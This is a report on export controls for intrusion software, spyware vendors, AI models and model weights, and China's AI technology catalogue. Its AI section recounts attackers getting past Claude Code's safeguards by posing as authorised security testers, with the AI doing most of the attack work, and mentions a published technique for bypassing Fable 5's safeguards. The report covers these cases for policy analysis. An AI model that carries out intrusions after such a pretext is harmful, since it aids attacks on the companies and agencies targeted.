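| 4D004 | Software that does the same |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing 4A005 or 4D004 items |
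| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using those items |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |

The same rule added an entry for equipment that monitors internet traffic across a whole city or country.

Exploits are not in the table. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that unpublished exploits and other intrusion software are normally EAR99, though military ones may come under the State Department's arms rules. A company can therefore need a license to export the program that delivers an exploit but not the exploit itself. This protects researchers, who often have to send working exploits to foreign vendors. It also leaves a gap, because a zero-day, an exploit for a flaw the vendor doesn't know about, can be the hardest part of an attack to obtain.

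The entries also do not cover vulnerability scanners, which find flaws without exploiting them, or port scanners and packet sniffers, which only examine a network. They do not cover penetration-testing tools that were not designed to avoid detection. The open-source version of Metasploit, a well-known penetration-testing program, is outside the EAR because it is published.

BIS treats remote testing much as it treated cloud computing in 2009. A tester who attacks a German client's network from a server in Virginia, with the client's permission, exports nothing. Installing the testing software on the client's network can be an export. A tester who takes the software abroad on a laptop can usually rely on a separate exception for tools of the trade.

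### How License Exception ACE works

License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, removes the license requirement from most sales of the listed items. The text in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* amounts to five questions, which an exporter can answer in this order:

1. **Is it a cybersecurity item?** ACE applies to the entries in the table and to the network monitoring equipment. Most products that also encrypt data come under the encryption entries and follow different rules.
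2. **Which country is it going to?** ACE does not cover countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba.
3. **Is the recipient a government?** ACE does not cover governments in Country Group D, which includes the countries under an arms embargo and others that raise concerns about national security or weapons proliferation. There are narrow exceptions for some US partners in the group, including Israel and Taiwan.
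4. **If the recipient is private, is it in Country Group D:1 or D:5?** These subgroups include China and Russia. ACE covers private recipients there only in certain cases. They include banks, insurers, civilian medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies, as well as exports for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
5. **What does the exporter know?** ACE is not available if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on an information system without the permission of its owner, operator or administrator.

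The third question can be hard to answer, because "government" includes anyone acting on a government's behalf. It also includes utilities and transportation companies in which a government owns at least 25 percent of the voting shares. But the definition excludes banks, insurers and the other favored recipients, so a state-owned bank in China is treated the same as a private one.

The rules for know-how are looser than those for tools. 4E001 doesn't cover technology that a company shares for vulnerability disclosure, even with a government, but a 4D004 program sent to a Chinese government agency for the same purpose needs a license. The difference is smaller in practice, because an American researcher who privately warns a Chinese company about a flaw in its product is probably also informing the Chinese government. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report such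 flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them.

Whether training requires a license can depend on who attends. ACE lets an American security specialist use controlled software to teach a Chinese company's incident response team without a license. If Chinese officials or their consultants join the class, the specialist may need a license to release the same material.

### One product, two kinds of buyer

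Suppose an American company sells a penetration-testing program that breaks into computers, hides from antivirus software and lets the tester control them from a central console. The program has no encryption, so it is a 4D004 item. The table shows how ACE applies to a bank and a police agency, assuming neither is on the Entity List.

| Buyer and purpose | Does ACE cover the sale? |
|---|---|
| German bank, to test its own network | Yes |
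| Chinese state-owned bank, to test its own network | Yes |
| Iranian bank, to test its own network | No |
| German police, to test their own network | Yes |
| German police, to break into suspects' phones | No |
| Chinese police, for any purpose | No |

Whether a sale to a bank needs a license depends mainly on the country. The exporter should still ask what the bank plans to test, because ACE would not cover the sale if the bank said it would use the program on a competitor's network.

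Whether a sale to the German police needs a license depends on how they plan to use the tool. If the exporter knows they plan to search suspects' phones remotely, it has to apply for a license, because the suspects do not give permission and the text of ACE has no exception for a court order. This applies even though the search may be legal in Germany. BIS could still approve the sale, but officials would see it first.

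The Chinese police cannot receive the program under ACE even to protect their own computers. Taiwan's police generally can't either, since Taiwan is also in Country Group D. But if they were investigating an attack on a bank, one of the narrow exceptions would let the American company send them "digital artifacts", such as malicious files it had found on the bank's systems.

### Encryption controls and the exclusion for authentication

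Many commercial penetration-testing products encrypt the data they send, and some can crack passwords. Either feature usually puts a product in 5D002, the entry for encryption software, as long as the encryption feature is present and usable. The company then relies on License Exception ENC, which requires BIS to classify this type of product first. ENC also has its own limits on sales to governments. For example, neither exception lets a company sell penetration-testing software to an intelligence agency in Country Group D.

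Until May 2022, a company could avoid ACE's fifth question, on unauthorized use, by adding encryption to its product and exporting it under ENC. BIS then applied the same restriction to penetration-testing and password-cracking tools exported under ENC.

Stricter rules cover products made mainly for secretly intercepting communications. These products need a license for export to every country, and their control list entries take priority over those for encryption and intrusion software. An American company that wrote spyware for recording phone calls might therefore be unable to use either license exception, ACE or ENC.

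Encryption controls apply to far more than hacking tools. 5D002 and its hardware counterpart, 5A002, cover products that use cryptography to keep data confidential, generally with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits. Nearly all modern products exceed that threshold because they typically use 128-bit or 256-bit keys.

The entries do not count cryptography used for digital signatures, for checking that nobody has altered a file, or for authentication, which means checking the identity of a user, device or program. A passkey, for example, lets someone log in to a website without a password. The website sends the person's phone a random number, the phone signs it with a secret key, and the website checks the signature. This takes strong cryptography but doesn't hide a message from anyone, and governments introduced encryption controls to stop rivals from hiding their communications.

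Because of this exclusion, fingerprint readers, smart cards, login software and electronic signature services are mostly free of encryption controls. Authentication includes encrypting passwords and PINs to protect them. But an identity product can lose the exclusion if it has other functions. If a company adds encrypted file storage to its login software, for example, the combined product would normally meet the description in 5D002. The company could probably still sell it widely, under ENC or as a mass-market item, but might first have to ask BIS for a classification or report its sales.

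### Spyware makers on the Entity List

These entries do little to control the best-known commercial spyware, because foreign companies make it abroad. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything and gives the operator access to calls, messages and location. Israel's Defense Ministry approves NSO's contracts. The US government has instead used the Entity List to restrict what spyware makers can buy.

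In November 2021, BIS added two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, to the Entity List. NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against activists, journalists and officials, according to *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, 2026). In July 2023, BIS added four companies from the group behind the Predator spyware: Intellexa firms in Greece and Ireland, and Cytrox firms in Hungary and North Macedonia. The stated aim was to limit their access to goods, software and technology that could help them develop surveillance tools, according to *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List* (HSToday).

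Engadget's *US bans trade with security firm NSO Group over Pegasus spyware* reported that suppliers cannot use license exceptions for sales to NSO and that BIS refuses applications by default. These restrictions apply even to ordinary laptops and servers if they are subject to the EAR. But the listing doesn't freeze NSO's money or stop it from selling Pegasus to other governments. A separate 2023 executive order limits which spyware US agencies can use.

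NSO has tried repeatedly to get off the list. In May 2025, White House staff canceled a meeting with the company after learning that it wanted to be removed, according to The Washington Post's *Pegasus spyware maker rebuffed in efforts to get off trade blacklist* (2025). An official said the administration had no plans to seek NSO's removal. To remove it, the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would have to agree that the company had stopped the conduct that led to its listing and no longer posed a significant risk. A former BIS official told the newspaper that all four would presumably approve if the administration wanted to accommodate Israel.

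An American company then bought a controlling stake in NSO, and David Friedman, ambassador to Israel in Trump's first term, became executive chairman. Friedman has said he expects the administration to be "receptive", CyberScoop reported. Lee asked Commerce in May 2026 to explain the administration's relationship with the company. The government had not announced the removal of NSO, Candiru, Intellexa or Cytrox by early December.

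Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump* suggests that American ownership could make NSO's place on the Entity List redundant, because the list covers only foreign companies. That seems too strong while NSO's developers work in Israel, since sending them a server would still be an export to a listed company. If NSO moved its development to the United States, its suppliers there would no longer be exporting anything.

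The Treasury has sanctioned people and companies linked to Intellexa since 2024, but it later lifted the sanctions on some of the group's "enablers". These sanctions are separate from the Entity List, and lifting them did not affect it. Senators objected to the lifting in a letter released by the Office of Senator Bennet and asked for a briefing by February 27, 2026.

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of lawmakers also called for penalties on three Indian companies that sell hacking as a service, including BellTroX, which researchers had linked to attacks on American nonprofits. Citizen Lab's *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms* (2026) reported that the request went to the Commerce secretary, while Starks's *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* (2026) reported that it went to the Treasury. Treasury sanctions would go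 further than a listing on Commerce's Entity List, because they would generally bar Americans from doing any business with the companies. A company that mostly sells its employees' hacking skills may need few of the exports that the Entity List can block.

### Effects on the spyware trade

Being on the Entity List has probably hurt NSO, but it is hard to say how much. NSO's chief executive testified that the company lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. Over the same period, it was fighting a lawsuit from WhatsApp. A jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in May 2025, which a judge later cut to about $4 million. Press investigations had also damaged NSO's reputation, and the 2023 executive order effectively closed the US government market to it. The listing may have discouraged investors and customers more than it limited NSO's supplies.

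The wider spyware industry survived. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries with connections to the spyware market. Many belong to complicated corporate groups such as Intellexa, which *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes as a web of holding companies and suppliers. BIS lists companies by name, so the people behind a listed company can set up another and keep trading until officials identify it.

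A dispute in Poland raises doubts about whether spyware makers sell only software. On December 2, 2026, Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had "full access" to what the previous government collected with Pegasus (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). A day earlier, prosecutors had announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus. NSO has long denied having such access, but Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show that the company monitors customers' systems and runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus. Amnesty also found evidence that Intellexa could remotely access its customers' systems.

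If Amnesty is right, these companies sell a continuing service as well as software, and a control on software exports doesn't cover the service. The companies would also find it harder to argue that they didn't know how customers were using their products.

### Effects on legitimate research

The burden on defenders appears much smaller than researchers feared in 2015, though there is little direct evidence. BIS projected 170 extra license applications a year and put the cost of the paperwork at $2,520. That figure covers only the half hour or so it takes to fill in each form, not the cost of classifying products, checking customers and hiring lawyers, including for sales that turn out not to need a license. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but nobody gave BIS a better one. BIS also had no shipment data for 4A005 and 4D004, so it based its estimate for the new entries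 on an assumed share of broader technology exports.

ACE covers nearly all private buyers outside Country Groups D:1 and D:5 unless the exporter has reason to suspect misuse. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argued that ACE would help only a narrow subset of exporters because it depends so heavily on the facts of each sale. The paper is right that ACE is complex, but "narrow" is misleading given how many buyers are covered.

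The most serious remaining complaint is about informal cooperation. A company told BIS that before communicating with researchers and bug bounty hunters (people who find flaws for a reward), exporters would have to check them for government ties. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, because otherwise a foreign government could get controlled tools through a private individual.

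Others wanted BIS to exempt routine sharing that isn't about fixing a particular flaw. BIS replied that most such sharing needs no exemption because the controls don't cover descriptions of attackers' methods or warnings about vulnerable products. The license requirement mainly affects researchers who privately exchange tools or detailed methods for writing exploits with people in countries such as China and Russia who are not responsible for fixing the flaws. They can avoid needing a license by publishing their work, but that also gives attackers the information.

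## Can an AI model be export-controlled for its hacking ability?

The US government has done this once, for 18 days in June 2026. It required the American company Anthropic to have a license to let foreigners use two of its Claude models, because officials feared that the models could help people break into computers. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement by letter and lifted it a week after a customer sued. It remains unclear whether the law allowed the requirement.

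The US control list has no entry that covers AI models for their hacking ability. Its entries for intrusion software apply to products specially designed to create, deliver or control it, so they probably don't cover a general-purpose model that can hack. BIS added some model weights to the list in January 2025, based on the amount of computation used to train them, but it never enforced that control and has since repealed it.

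### The June 2026 directive

In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of industry partners a preview of Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. On June 9 it released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic had warned that without its safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage", according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

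On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any "foreign person" could use either model, anywhere in the world. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers and feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities.

The EAR broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, as well as any company not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore barred a German engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa, but not a German colleague with permanent residency. It also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. A website can estimate a user's location but not their nationality. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed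 available.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and noted that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It still wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts."

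Commerce eased the order on June 26. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to an unnamed source quoted by Reuters in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. One likely reason is that the government could vet a short list of Mythos 5 users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

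On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Before that, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and replies and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old safeguards did. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

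Anthropic also committed to giving government officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, telling them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping write a voluntary industry standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed both letters, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His use of "approve" is notable because no US law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

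### How one letter can create a license requirement

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. Several sections of the EAR let BIS notify a company that it needs a license for particular transactions, even if nothing on the control list requires one. The requirement binds only the recipient and can take effect at once. BIS does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments. Such a letter restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025.

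A letter is useful when officials need to act on a risk quickly and a regulation would take months. Its main drawback is secrecy. Other developers can't see what standard the government applied, and customers can't tell how long the restriction might last. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the public learned the terms of the June 12 letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

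The letter rested on two legal grounds:

- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Emerging technology.** A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

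The military-intelligence ground is much narrower than the order. It could justify keeping the models from a Chinese intelligence agency, but the letter also barred ordinary foreign users, such as a dentist in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but the firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, also treats the controls as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

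Officials could answer that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a hostile intelligence agency would not sign up under its own name. That is a reason to check customers carefully, but it seems a weaker reason to bar employees whom Anthropic had already hired and vetted. The second letter exempted those employees.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers. The user sends a request over the internet and gets a reply, but never receives the model's weights or code. The June letter treated this as an export, although BIS had advised since 2009 that this kind of remote use of software was not an export, and companies had built their businesses on that advice.

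For people abroad, Commerce has to show that the developer sent an item out of the country. For foreigners in the United States, it has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, ordinary use of Fable 5 probably isn't a deemed export. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The EAR also exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

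Commerce's best reply involves distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this with Claude. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, giving someone access to the model begins to resemble giving them the model itself. But distillation takes many queries, and the letter required a license for even one, so a limit on each customer's usage would have fit this theory better.

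Another possibility, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology. US rules already cover some know-how for developing intrusion software. If a hosted model gave a user in Russia detailed instructions for writing such software, the developer might need a license for that answer, even though a model wrote it. Just Security also distinguishes controls on what a model produces from controls on its weights. Controlling answers would target the danger more directly. The June letter instead named the two models, without identifying any controlled item that they would help someone make.

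One possible defense for Anthropic was that the EAR do not cover software that a company has already made widely available. Harvard Law Review considers this defense plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about releases. If Fable 5's users never receive the model, it is hard to claim that Anthropic has published it.

The government has a stronger case when employees can open the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, such access is probably a release of technology. If a control applied to the weights, an AI company could therefore need a license to give them to a foreign engineer, but not to let the same engineer use the finished product.

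Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, challenged the controls in court on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. It also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which the sanctions laws protect from government restriction. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving much less for a judge to block.

Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write an agency's existing power into law to prevent lawsuits. However, BIS' own behavior also supports the reading. When it restricted foreign data centers in November 2026, it required a license for the chips, so it did not need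 to claim that renting them out was an export.

### Was the directive justified?

Officials were worried about military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, Reuters reported. In a recent example, Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The attackers had gotten past the safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorized tests. A more capable model could make such a campaign more dangerous, and attackers might get past its safeguards with the same lie.

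The administration also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic, by contrast, says that it and outside testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

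Security professionals argued that the order put the people who defend computer systems at a disadvantage by limiting their access to the models, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, reported that Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone, so American defenders lost them too. Some of the harm may last, since CyberScoop expected the new safeguards to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work.

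The order was also far stricter than the rules for tools designed specifically to break into computers. A German bank can generally buy penetration-testing software from an American company without a license if it plans to test its own network, but for 18 days the order barred such a bank from using Fable 5, even to summarize a meeting.

Critics also argued that the order achieved little because comparable models were still available. When Anthropic repeated the work in the Amazon report, several less capable models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Moonshot AI is a Chinese company, so the Commerce Department can't make it withdraw its model with a letter.

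Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the test shows only what users could get by going around the safeguards in one way, not what they could do if the safeguards failed completely. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Independent tests of earlier models also found a gap. GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The Mythos preview had succeeded more often. The availability of similar models is therefore a good argument against recalling Fable 5 over this report, but a weaker one against ever restricting the underlying model.

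Much of the dispute was about how serious a failure has to be before the government steps in, and there was no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score close to zero on the first criterion. The scores would be more credible if someone other than the developers assigned them.

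The order may also have made foreign customers less willing to depend on American models. A critic in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, conceded that an export control could be justifiable for a model this capable, but warned against using the chip controls as a template. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Low prices probably explain much of the increase, and an order that lasted less than three weeks can't explain most of it. But a company in Paris that lost a service overnight has good reason to want a model it can run on its own machines.

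The government has not turned the June letter into a general rule. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could define which models concern it and list them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet permanently placed on the control list. Every developer would then know which models were controlled. The administration instead wrote a framework for model releases but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

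### ECCN 4E091 and the control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took a more conventional approach by adding an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced AI models. Someone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards or study it to build a competitor. The entry did not cover the use of hosted models, so a bank in Brazil could have kept sending questions to a model in Virginia. But the developer would have needed permission to put a copy of the weights on a server in São Paulo, unless an exception applied.

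The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of how much that is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it is trained on. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. The threshold was about 30 times higher.

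The entry exempted open-weight models of any size, as King & Spalding explained. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded the threshold, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The table applies these tests to four imaginary models.

| Training operations | Are the weights public? | Compared with the best open-weight model | Covered by 4E091? |
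|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | No | More powerful | No |
| 3 × 10^26 | No | More powerful | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26 | No | Less powerful | No |
| 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Any | No |

The second exemption meant the control would loosen automatically as open-weight models improved. This made sense, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. The exemption also meant a Chinese company could free some American models from the control by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

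BIS also tried to cover training abroad. Its guidance listed a new "red flag", or warning sign, for cloud providers that would help train a model covered by 4E091 for companies based in certain countries.

Computation is easy to measure in advance but a rough guide to hacking ability. A developer could train a fairly small model intensively on software flaws and stay well below 10^26 operations, while a huge model for predicting the weather could exceed that threshold. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation each year, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable.

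The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, though BIS had said more than a year earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The letter to Anthropic did not rely on the entry. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that BIS formally repealed the rule in November. The repeal also removed the control on weights. No US entry now specifically covers powerful models, but sending unpublished weights abroad can still require a license, for example if the recipient is on the Entity List or if the exporter knows that the weights will serve a weapons program.

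### Why published weights escape most controls

Publishing a model's weights puts them outside the EAR, however dangerous the model is. The same is true of most other software. The policy behind this exclusion is older than modern AI and stems partly from the government's failed attempt in the 1990s to contain strong encryption, when programmers were already sharing the methods freely.

Even if Congress removed the exclusion, people would still have the copies of published weights they had already downloaded. On June 12, Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 around the world within hours because every user depended on its servers. A developer that has published its model's weights can't turn off those copies or see who is using them. Safeguards that run as separate programs on the developer's servers, like Anthropic's classifiers, don't come with the download. Users can also retrain the model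 to answer questions it would originally have refused.

Some people don't think this settles the matter. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that government safety reviews should cover open-weight models too, and that someone must find a way to restrict those that fail. It also quoted the AI reporter Tony Peng, who disagrees. He says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is probably right that a ban wouldn't stop determined attackers, but it could still keep a dangerous model off the large cloud services and download sites where most people would otherwise find it.

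### Where controls could still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish their weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Existing US law offers a few possible chokepoints, each with a serious weakness.

Commerce's most direct option is to act before publication. Weights don't qualify for the exclusion until the developer releases them, so Commerce could send the developer a letter like Anthropic's. Courts might object. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are long lists of numbers that people can't read, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers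 it unclear whether they count as speech. But he recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. The administration has also shown little interest in restricting American open-weight models. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested that the United States should export them (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025).

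Controlling chips is another option, because a model needs chips to run. Controls on chips and data centers can limit how many copies of a model a Chinese company runs and how many customers it serves. They do much less against a small group of hackers, who may need only one or two servers. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data center rent a Chinese company more than 90 servers without a license.

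The government can also pressure the developers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, July 2026) predicted that the administration would put several Chinese technology firms on the Entity List to protect investment in American models. A listing would make it harder for a firm to buy American chips and software for its next model, but it would not stop the firm from publishing that model or stop anyone from using the ones it has already released. Only the Chinese government could prevent publication, and Uren reported that it was considering export restrictions of its own.

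## How does China control exports of its own AI technology?

China mainly restricts the transfer of AI technology to foreigners, not their use of it. No one needs a Chinese license for a retailer in Brazil to send requests to a Chinese model over the internet, but the developer might need one to install the same model on the retailer's own servers.

China controls exports of its AI technology mainly through a government list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to it. Companies have had to register exports of those technologies since that day, without waiting for the new catalogue to take effect.

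### The catalogue and the sale of TikTok

China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted export technologies is one of its three main export control lists, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated the July 2025 edition. The other two lists cover dual-use items. The catalogue restricts many more technologies than it prohibits.

Each entry has a code. In 266505X, the code for a proposed entry on AI agents, 26 is the year, 65 stands for software and information technology services, and 05 is a sequence number. The X means exports need a license, while a J would mean a ban.

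Under regulations from 2002, a company has to apply for approval before it starts serious negotiations with a foreign buyer. If officials approve, they issue a letter of intent, and the company can then sign a contract and apply for the export license. This lets the government intervene early, when a deal is easier to stop.

The catalogue became widely known in August 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. On August 28, China added to it "personalized push technology based on data analysis", which covers software that chooses what to show each user. The description seemed to fit TikTok's core algorithm, and experts advised companies such as ByteDance to pause negotiations and get a license first, according to IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?* The US government couldn't make China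 grant a license for the algorithm.

In July 2025, the government removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques from the list and added methods for making battery materials and extracting lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

### How the Manus deal led to wider controls

Manus, which makes AI agents, developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it had ended the deal. Rong (2026) argues in *No Escape: China's "AI Ban"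 Shakes the World* that the case strongly influenced China's export policy.

The government stopped the sale only after the company's leading engineers had left the country. Rules on outbound investment, in force since July 1, 2026, address that problem more directly. According to the law firm Zhong Lun (2026), they forbid investors from moving controlled technology abroad by sending technical staff, giving guidance across borders or training people. An engineer who flies to Singapore to explain a restricted method to colleagues could therefore be making an illegal transfer, even without bringing any files.

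In the same months, the Commerce Ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies about keeping Chinese technology and promising start-ups out of Western hands. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported that the talks covered limits on foreign downloads of model weights. According to the risk consultancy RANE's (2026) summary of a Reuters report, officials were also considering restricting funding for AI start-ups and making it a national security offense to steal or leak proprietary model technology. The draft that followed in October was much more lenient toward open-weight models than these discussions had suggested.

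### Announcement No. 48

The Ministry of Commerce (2026) published the draft with the Ministry of Science and Technology as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 of them and require a license to export the other 26. The public could comment until November 15.

The announcement also created the registration duty, which is separate from the draft and took effect at once. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must register on the ministry's website if it will do one of the following:

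1. Transfer ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent
2. License technology from China for use abroad
3. Let a foreign person or company become the owner or actual controller of technology in China
4. Make any other kind of export for which the ministry has specifically required registration

Meta's purchase of a company like Manus would probably fall under the third item if the technology were still in China. If the company had moved to Singapore before the purchase, transferring the technology to its office there could have fallen under the first or second.

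The company has to identify itself and the recipient, describe the technology and its intended use, and give the destination and expected price. Exports that had begun but not finished by October 16 must also be registered. Registration is not a license, and the announcement doesn't require companies to wait for approval. The ban on the 14 technologies begins only when the revised catalogue takes effect, and the registration duty ends then. Until then, the ministry learns who is selling what to whom, which should help it decide how strict to be.

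### Which models would need a license

Under the draft, a developer would need a license to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, Rong reports:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first number is the same as in the American control on model weights, which BIS issued in January 2025 but never enforced. The second catches many models that the first would miss. Large models often use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed for training. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, the amount of text it would need to reach the first threshold is:

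10^26 ÷ (6 × 50 billion) ≈ 333 trillion tokens

That is more than 20 times what DeepSeek used for V3. The model would still need a license because of its size.

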